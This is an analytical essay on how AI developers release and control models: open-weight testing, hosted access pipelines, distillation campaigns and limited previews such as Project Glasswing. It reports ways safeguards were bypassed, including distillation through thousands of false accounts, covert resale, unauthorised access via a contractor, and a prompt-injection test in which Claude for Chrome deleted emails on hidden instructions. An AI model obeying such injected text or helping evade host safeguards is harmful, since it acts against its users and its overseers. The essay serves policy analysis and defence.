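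OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a second test, which is whether the release would make open models in general more capable in biology. On most of the evaluations, an existing open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. This comparison measures marginal risk directly. In 2019, OpenAI could only estimate that risk from conversations with other laboratories.

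Worst-case testing avoids the main weaknesses of staging. Testers examine the model the developer intends to publish, so they don't have to extrapolate from a smaller one. They modify it as an attacker would, rather than waiting for an attacker to do so in public. They do this before anything is published, so the developer can still withhold the model if the results are bad.

This method can also miss harms. Testers look for the harms they have thought of, in this case in two fields, whereas the public found uses for GPT-2 that nobody at OpenAI had planned. The testers also estimated the worst case using the methods available in one summer, while an attacker has years to work on the weights and can use techniques developed later.

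OpenAI also ran the tests and made the decision, but it brought in outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The first material the reviewers received included results from applying the method to a different model, o4-mini. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the testing but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

The practice was unusual at the time. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Meta and DeepSeek released open weights without visibly trying to find out what malicious fine-tuning could do to them. This is one commentator's impression, and companies may run tests that they don't publish.

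A developer can also test a model in stages before publishing any weights. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it hosted first and planned to release later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days. Z.AI's staged testing of GLM-5.3 in 2026 went better, by its own account. The stages differed in who could use the model, and until the last one Z.AI could still change its mind about publishing the weights.

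## Structured access: use of a model without possession of it

Z.AI kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private only until its tests were over. A developer can also keep a model's weights private indefinitely and still let people use the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 from 2020. Shevlane uses GPT-3 as his main example of structured access. Under structured access, the developer has to stop users from doing harm with the model, deliberately or by accident, and from escaping the restrictions by altering the model or building another like it.

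### The file and the tool

A developer that hosts a trained model lets people use it but keeps the file containing its weights. If the developer publishes the weights, people can copy the file as well as use the model.

Shevlane compares structured access to DNA synthesis. Some biology laboratories print DNA sequences to order. Most customers want them for research, but someone could in theory use them to make a biological weapon, so the laboratories have to screen their orders. The customer receives the DNA but not the printer. As more people acquire their own printers, screening orders protects less, and some biosecurity researchers want manufacturers to build locks into the machines. Screening orders resembles hosting a model, while the locks resemble safeguards inside a copy that the user owns.

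Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for limits on who may use a model and for what. A developer can build these controls into the software or into its own procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, so that the model contains little medical information, or it could turn away customers who plan to diagnose patients. The procedural control is more precise, because it would still let a medical publisher use the model to edit a textbook.

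Neither control lasts if users can change or rebuild the model. Someone with the weights can train it on the missing medical knowledge. Someone with the training code and data can repeat the training without the part that penalises unsafe behaviour, then share the result with everyone the developer refused access. Use controls therefore depend on what Shevlane calls modification and reproduction controls. The developer keeps the weights and training code private, defends its servers against theft, and limits how many questions each customer can ask, so that customers can't easily train a copy on the answers.

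Shevlane thinks a developer can't avoid these problems by publishing only some of the information about a model. Partial disclosure works for facts, in his view, because a government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other details secret. But with instructions, "there exists no sweet spot" at which users know enough only for beneficial uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without part of its code. He grants that people determined enough to find a substitute for that code may be more responsible on average, but considers this a very imprecise way to select users.

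The developer of a hosted model can't take back its answers or stop recipients from passing them on. If a model writes a working program to break into a server, closing the user's account won't delete the program. A user who collects enough answers can also use them to train a new model.

### Why hosting is stronger than a protected local copy

Shevlane considers whether a developer could give people a copy of a model and still control it. The developer could require a licence key that expires, or convert the software into a form that is hard to read. Researchers have also tried to make models resist fine-tuning. One method, MimosaNet, adds weights that leave performance unchanged until someone modifies them, and then the model's behaviour changes drastically. Another is to train a smaller, simpler model to imitate the original and distribute only the imitation, which is harder to adapt.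 A developer can also encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key.

Shevlane calls controlling local copies "an uphill struggle". The user owns the computer and can attack the protections in private for as long as they like. A developer that hosts the model sees every request and can change the rules after launch. Shevlane relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, people can no longer reverse them. A host can wait for some of those effects to appear and then narrow or withdraw the service.

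Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy of the model because they can't rely on always having an internet connection. Hosting also takes money and staff that a university laboratory may not have, so Shevlane suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide what access each user gets. A developer can sometimes share a model's outputs without building an interface. In 2020 DeepMind used its protein model AlphaFold 2 to predict structures associated with COVID-19, gave biologists the predictions, and kept the model on its own machines.

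### What happens to a hosted request

Suppose a programmer at a small company wants a hosted model to look for flaws in the company's code. The details vary between hosts, but her request passes through roughly these steps.

1. She opens an account. The host may ask for little more than an email address and a payment card, or it may check who she is. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations using its API, which IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025) describes. It requires a government-issued document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.
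2. She accepts the terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit malicious hacking and attempts to get round the company's safeguards, among many other things. Terms can't physically stop anyone, but they tell honest customers where the limits are and give the host grounds to act later.
3. The host counts her requests and rejects any above her limit.
4. Software screens the request, often with a small model called a classifier, which developers train to recognise dangerous subjects. It can block the request or flag it for attention.
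5. The main model receives the request and may refuse it, if the developer has trained it to refuse requests of that kind.
6. Software screens the answer before she sees it. In 2026 OpenAI added checks that detect and hold back an answer in mid-flow if it might expose the model's hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.
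7. The host logs the exchange under her account.
8. Software searches the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal, and investigators follow up what it finds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks of abusive users that the company had stopped and reported since February 2024.
9. If she has broken the rules, the host can suspend her account. OpenAI's customers may appeal.

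The screening and refusals in steps 4 to 6 can prevent harm. The later steps mostly limit how often harm happens, which matters because a determined user will try more than once. Suppose the request filter, the model's refusals and the answer filter each miss 20% of dangerous requests, and that they fail independently. A dangerous request then gets through all three 0.8% of the time. Someone who can make 100 attempts still has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. If the host suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 8%, but someone who can open ten accounts can still make 100 attempts. The screening is therefore much more useful when new accounts are hard to get.

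In practice the three layers don't fail independently. A request that seems harmless enough to pass the filter may also get past the model, so the true figure for a single attempt could be well above 0.8%. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's identity verification was a "baby step", because criminals can hijack the login of someone who has already passed it.

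### From approving applications to monitoring them

When OpenAI gave other companies access to GPT-3, it required them to get its approval before offering a product based on the model. According to Shevlane, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It decided on the rest, including tools for writing social media posts, case by case. It discouraged open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions.

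A company could build that narrow chatbot without retraining the model. Its program would insert each user's question into a template that contained a few mathematics questions with answers and a politics question answered with a polite refusal. GPT-3 tended to continue the pattern. OpenAI could see the templates that customers sent, so in theory it could notice if a customer turned the mathematics chatbot into a general one.

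The approval process lasted about two years. According to the changelog in OpenAI's policies, the company clarified a ban on generators of tweets and Instagram posts in February 2021. On 25 October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later it stopped asking them to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. At the end of November it launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot for the public, the kind of product it had discouraged customers from building.

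Approval gives the host a chance to stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, but the host has to rely on what applicants say they will build, and an applicant with bad intentions can describe a harmless product. Monitoring shows what customers actually do, though by then some may have done damage. Monitoring also takes far fewer staff per customer than approval, which matters for a service with millions of users.

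While OpenAI was relaxing its approval rules, it also began letting customers obtain embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a piece of text, and fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data. The fine-tuned model stayed on OpenAI's servers. Shevlane saw this as a way to recover some of the flexibility of open release, with the developer vetting each proposed change. The vetting is essential because customers have used hosted fine-tuning to override safeguards.

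OpenAI has since reintroduced prior approval for a few uses. Under the policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, customers need its permission for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. OpenAI can also exempt individual partners from some of its other rules, under conditions that apply only to the approved use.

### Getting past the safeguards

Premise (3) requires these controls to work well enough against people determined to defeat them. Such people can bypass the safeguards, use the model's answers to train a copy, or buy access from someone who already has it. The evidence from 2026 supports a modest version of the premise. Hosts detected and shut down large operations, but often after the operators had already done a good deal.

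Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored hackers, spyware sellers and criminals who built a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers continually test its safeguards and look for ways around them. One group resembled Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-linked hacking group. This group used AI at nearly every stage of an espionage campaign against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

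Anthropic ended these operations, but in the Ukrainian case its controls hadn't prevented much of the work. The report covers only the most notable cases of misuse that Anthropic found, so it doesn't show what proportion of attackers the company catches. Only one case, of distillation, involved its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. That might be because those models have better safeguards, or because fewer people could use them.

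A company that hosts its model can at least investigate misuse. Anthropic could trace what each group had done, strengthen its safeguards and share information with the authorities. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had generated comments and cartoons attacking US policy on technology and tariffs. If those people had used a downloaded model, its developer might have found the cartoons online without learning which model had produced them.

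### Copying a model through its answers

Companies often distil their own large models by training smaller, cheaper ones on the outputs. Most leading developers prohibit customers from using their models' outputs this way to build competing models, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. OpenAI had made similar allegations to a US congressional committee earlier that month, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company. In September Anthropic made accusations against seven Chinese laboratories. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic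 Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* lists most of them, including Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports on a July campaign against OpenAI's models, which the company described at the end of September.

| Accuser, and date in 2026 | Accused | Accounts | Exchanges or requests |
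|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | About 24,000 across all three companies | More than 150,000 |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | As above | More than 3.4 million |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | As above | More than 13 million |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | More than 3,500 | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 5,380 | More than 23 million, May to July |
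| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, for the core of the activity | More than 4,000, within a related group of over 15,000 | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July |

All these figures come from the accusers' records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February allegations to argue for US controls on chip exports. OpenAI was unsure whether a single group had run the whole July campaign. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also described the requests as attempts that may not have succeeded.

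The accused companies and their defenders have disputed the charge. After the White House said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable, the company denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Researchers interviewed in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. China's commerce ministry said that allegations of industrial-scale distillation had no "factual or legal basis", according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold Chinese rivals back.

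Most of these replies came before the more detailed September reports, and Tian's point about common practice doesn't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts. The sceptics do have a strong point about results, since the millions of exchanges someone collected don't show how much a particular model improved because of them.

OpenAI has tried to measure part of that effect. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) explains that the company trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the stronger model's exact reasoning, which users can't normally see, and the other from what users do see, including summaries of the reasoning. The student with the full reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when both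 had the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other student did better when they had less. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit how much cyber ability a student model acquires. Given these mixed results, hiding it looks like a partial defence.

The counts also show why a limit on each account is a weak defence. In OpenAI's case, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days, an average of four each, and many ordinary customers send more than that in a morning. The host instead has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike. OpenAI did so within days of the peak and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February, but it attributed almost seven times as many exchanges to the company between May and July. Better detection might explain some of the increase, but if Anthropic's attribution is right, the earlier bans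 hadn't kept Moonshot out.

A host can still make copying slower and more expensive. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, according to OKDIARIO. It has also made the hidden reasoning harder to extract. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Because the model changed too, the improvement may not come from the safeguards alone. Outside attackers may also find methods that the automated ones missed.

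A developer that publishes weights can't make a repair like this to existing copies. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware and generate unlimited training material with its reasoning in full view, although a rival would often find it easier to start from the weights. A host has a different problem. Some of the companies that Anthropic accuses, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, publish weights. If one of them transferred a dangerous ability from a hosted model to an open-weight one, anyone could download that model, and premise (4) would fail for that ability.

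### Access through someone else's account

Many people use hosted models through an intermediary. A model router, for instance, gives customers a single account and forwards their requests to models from several developers. This is convenient and usually legitimate, but the developer may see only the router's account, so it can't tell whether a suspicious series of requests comes from one customer or many. If it suspends the account, it also cuts off the honest customers.

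Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required platforms to get its review and approval before giving others direct access to its models. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) identifies model routers and AI gateways as the main targets. A company doesn't need approval just to build a model into its own product, so a travel agency can still add a chatbot to its website. The policy gives no criteria for approving an intermediary.

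Anthropic's terms for schools prohibit customers from reselling its services "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". The commercial terms contain the same clause, according to ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms. Anthropic's terms for individual users also prohibit resale. The company can suspend commercial customers who break its use restrictions.

These rules will mainly affect intermediaries that have a reputation and a business to protect. An established router has good reason to apply for approval and to remove abusive customers when a developer asks. Another clause won't deter someone who is already breaking the terms by using false identities. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a resale service through an undisclosed shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The host has to detect a seller like that to stop it. Authorised partners can also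 leave gaps in protection. OpenAI worked with outside providers to shut down accounts that had reached its models through them, and it still has to bring partner-hosted versions up to the level of protection it gives its own.

Unlike a developer that has published its weights, a host can see requests sent through an unauthorised channel. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but it says that Moonshot used false accounts, mostly with apparent locations in Singapore and Japan, to pass its own customers' questions to Claude without telling them. The Free Press Journal reports that one of those customers, whom Anthropic considered likely to belong to the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic's regional ban didn't keep that user out, but because the question reached its servers, Anthropic could read it, trace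 the accounts and close them. Anthropic could also see private information from people who had never agreed to share anything with it, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

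## Limited previews and phased rollouts

A company that hosts its model can choose who gets access first and how quickly to extend it to everyone else. In trusted testing, the company gives early access to people who will look for faults, so that it can fix them before the public encounters them. A limited preview gives a small, selected group early access. If the model has a dangerous capability, the preview is usually meant to give defenders time to repair what they can before attackers get something similar. In a phased rollout, the company widens access in steps, so that an unforeseen problem hurts few people while demand grows.

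The purpose of a restriction determines when it should end. Testing can stop once testers no longer find serious faults, but defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have an equally capable model, even if the defenders have not finished. Companies often claim several purposes at once. Early access also has commercial value because it can reward the highest-paying customers and attract publicity.

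### Claude in a thousand browsers

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. It gave access to 1,000 subscribers on Max, its most expensive plan for individuals, and put other applicants on a waiting list. The main worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read an email with instructions to delete messages for security reasons, and it deleted them without asking the user.

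Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. The rate fell to 11.2% after the company made Claude ask before risky actions such as purchases, blocked it from some categories of website, and added classifiers to spot suspicious instructions. On a separate set of four attacks that exploit browser features, such as form fields people can't see, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

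An attack success rate of 11.2% is still bad for anyone who encounters many attacks. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 70%. But if every user encountered one attack, about 112 people would be harmed in a pilot of 1,000, compared with 112,000 in a launch to a million. The small pilot therefore limited the damage while Anthropic looked for attacks that its own tests had missed. The published rates came from those tests, not from the pilot's users, so they don't show how much Anthropic learned from the pilot. Starting with Max subscribers also gave people a reason to buy the plan. By the end of the year, Anthropic had opened the extension to all paying subscribers.

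### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

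Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave model access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

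Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start. It also needed time to develop safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. The commercial benefits were considerable too. The credits introduced some of the world's largest technology buyers to Anthropic's newest model, and three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically.

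Anthropic reported in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. At one bank, the newer model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

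Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It also said that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public. The safeguards may have passed their last tests that week, or Anthropic may have decided to accept weaker ones. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

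The public has had access to this class of model since then, except while Fable 5 was suspended under US export controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the arrangement in late 2026, in which Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The price of Mythos has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a permanent programme for verified security professionals, so the separate access that began as a temporary preview is now permanent.

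### Uninvited users

On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) summarises how they got in. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access to the company's systems. The group guessed where the model was by combining this access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data. They had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

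Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. It had detected no breach beyond those systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

Vetting the Glasswing partners could not have prevented this breach, because the intruders came in through a supplier. Even when the list of customers is short, every organisation that helps build or run a model adds people who might let others in. Still, the group reportedly gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it found the route.

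### GPT-6 Astra goes on sale

OpenAI had previously put another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through a government-approved preview. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access within days.

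This sequence gave defenders notice but hardly any time with the model before its public release. Rolling it out to customers over several days could help OpenAI catch a fault in the service before it affected everyone, but a company can't fix much software in that time. OpenAI relied mainly on limits on the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests.

By November OpenAI was selling models with the same rating without first restricting access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both reached Critical in cybersecurity, and that Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers could use both at launch. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that OpenAI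 restricted some high-risk cyber requests and planned to support approved defensive research through Daybreak.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows the commercial pressure to sell such models widely. It advertises a 20% price cut for Astra and says that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's input price is $2 per million tokens, less than a tenth of Mythos Preview's. The two companies rate danger differently, so the models may not be equally capable. But OpenAI no longer treated its own highest cyber rating as a reason for a long preview. If its filters fail, every paying customer will have access to the capabilities those filters were blocking.

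### Two weeks with Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first limited it to a small group of governments and trusted partners. Most of them came through its Fairwind programme for cyber defenders. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vetted each organisation, restricted use to approved teams and banned reselling or sharing access. Google used the preview to test its safeguards further, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*.

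The preview lasted two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google then opened the model worldwide to developers, companies and subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans, but not to free users. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens, due to double after 30 November. A version with looser cyber restrictions remains limited to Fairwind, which Google said it would open to hundreds more partners.

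Two weeks is a plausible length for a last round of safeguard tests, but it was a very short head start. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average just to write a patch for one serious flaw discovered by Mythos Preview. Google also had reasons to hurry. It had abandoned its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro, and The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* describes the wider release as an attempt to recover ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. Charging for access at each stage kept demand down and brought in revenue, so caution is hard to separate from ordinary sales strategy.

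### Fixing flaws before time runs out

The case for giving defenders a head start depends on three premises: they can fix the flaws in the time available, the right defenders have access, and attackers don't have an equally capable model in the meantime. Glasswing provides the best evidence on all three because it ran for months and left public records.

To make a flaw harmless before attackers can find it, people have to discover it, check it, report it, write a patch and get users to install the patch. Mythos made discovery much faster, but people still do most of the other work. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the model's findings and write reports, and it calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

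The figures in the table cover Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source software, using Mythos and other Claude models, and exclude what the partners found in their own products. The early figures for reports and patches come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and the latest ones come from Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings (2026). The last column gives lower counts from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, and from a later analysis described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's own ledger of findings.

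| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | Fixed, in Garrity's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | No count |
| September | 26,153 | About 2,300, from the ledger | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, according to Anthropic. The backlog of unpatched flaws had roughly tripled since early summer, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were fixing about 100 a month, so clearing it at that rate would take more than three and a half years. Anthropic warns that 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without independent checks and may include false alarms. Even if a third of the backlog were false or duplicate reports, fixing the rest would take about two and a half years.

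Garrity also compares his 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates. This makes the project look worse than it is, because nobody has yet reviewed most of the candidates or told a maintainer about them. The difference between 217 and 629 is harder to explain. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, which may explain part of the difference. But between September and November the dashboard gained 208 patches, while Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger. He suspects that Anthropic doesn't check its records carefully. The company hadn't replied to Infosecurity Magazine before the article appeared.

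A patch protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites an estimate by Tuskira, a security company, that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to a working fix inside a large organisation. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), an executive at Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, estimated that the largest US companies take over 40 days on average to install a critical patch.

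Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many rivals would have comparable models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By Tuskira's estimate, a flaw reported in April 2026 could be fixed almost everywhere by September, well before then. A flaw reported in November might not be fixed until the following April, when attackers could already have a similar model. The head start was therefore long enough to fix the earliest findings, but it is doubtful that it was long enough for most of the later ones.

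Publishing a patch can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

Companies that own their code did much better than the volunteers, since they could fix it without first persuading someone outside the company to look at a report. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Customers of Claude Security, a product that Anthropic launched in the spring, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a public model weaker than Mythos.

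### Defenders who were left outside

Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access because one repair to the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, can protect everyone who installs it. A small hospital benefits from that repair if it has someone to install the update, but it gets no help with the booking system a local contractor wrote for it. An attacker with a similar model could examine that system as easily as a bank's.

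Small organisations are common targets of cyberattacks. At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to a count cited in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). About 200 organisations had the most advanced cyber tools in June, when Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need them.

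Being left out of a limited preview matters less if weaker models are good enough. Axios argues that they often are, and the Claude Security figures support this for the more ordinary flaws. But attackers can use weaker models too. There is also less to gain from giving a few defenders a better model first when defenders can already do a lot with a public one.

Open-source maintainers could apply for access, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 of their projects for flaws, but many had no time to deal with the results. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many people were searching the code with the same AI tools, so the list could receive several reports of one flaw. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, saw its monthly security messages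 rise from about nine to roughly 70. Both accounts are in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Glasswing caused only part of this load, since people using other AI tools were also sending reports.

The quality of the reports was uneven. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Garrity found in September that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix, so maintainers can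 spend time on a "true positive" that leads to no new repair.

The flood of reports prompted others to act. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports of flaws and coordinate patches. IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers. Chainguard, a smaller security company, committed 100 engineers and hopes to become a maintainer of last resort for abandoned projects. Anthropic built a scanner that maintainers can run when they choose, though they must sort through the findings themselves. The head start might have been more useful if more people had been available to make repairs in April.

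### Whether attackers had an equal

Critics doubted from the start that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, guessed that it was "probably not as bad as they say". He cited the security researcher Heidy Khlaaf and admitted he hadn't been able to try the model. Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

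The most specific challenge came from Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and found that the models recovered much of the same analysis. He concludes that a security team's advantage lies mainly in the system it builds around a model. If so, attackers could have built their own system without waiting for Mythos's release.

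Fort is chief scientist at Aisle, a company that sells such a system. He also gave the small models the relevant code. In practice, someone first has to find the few faulty lines among millions, and many flaws are useless to an attacker who can't write a working exploit. Mythos did both, according to Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Fort's findings and the institute's can both be true, because open-weight models may have been nearly as good at recognising a flaw in front of them but much worse at carrying out a whole attack, in which case a head start was useful for carrying out attacks and much less so for recognising flaws.

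The preview made the dispute hard to settle because few sceptics could use the model, and Anthropic could not publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers. As a partial remedy, it published a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic discloses a flaw, anyone can check that the details match the hash. A match proves that the company had written up the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious.

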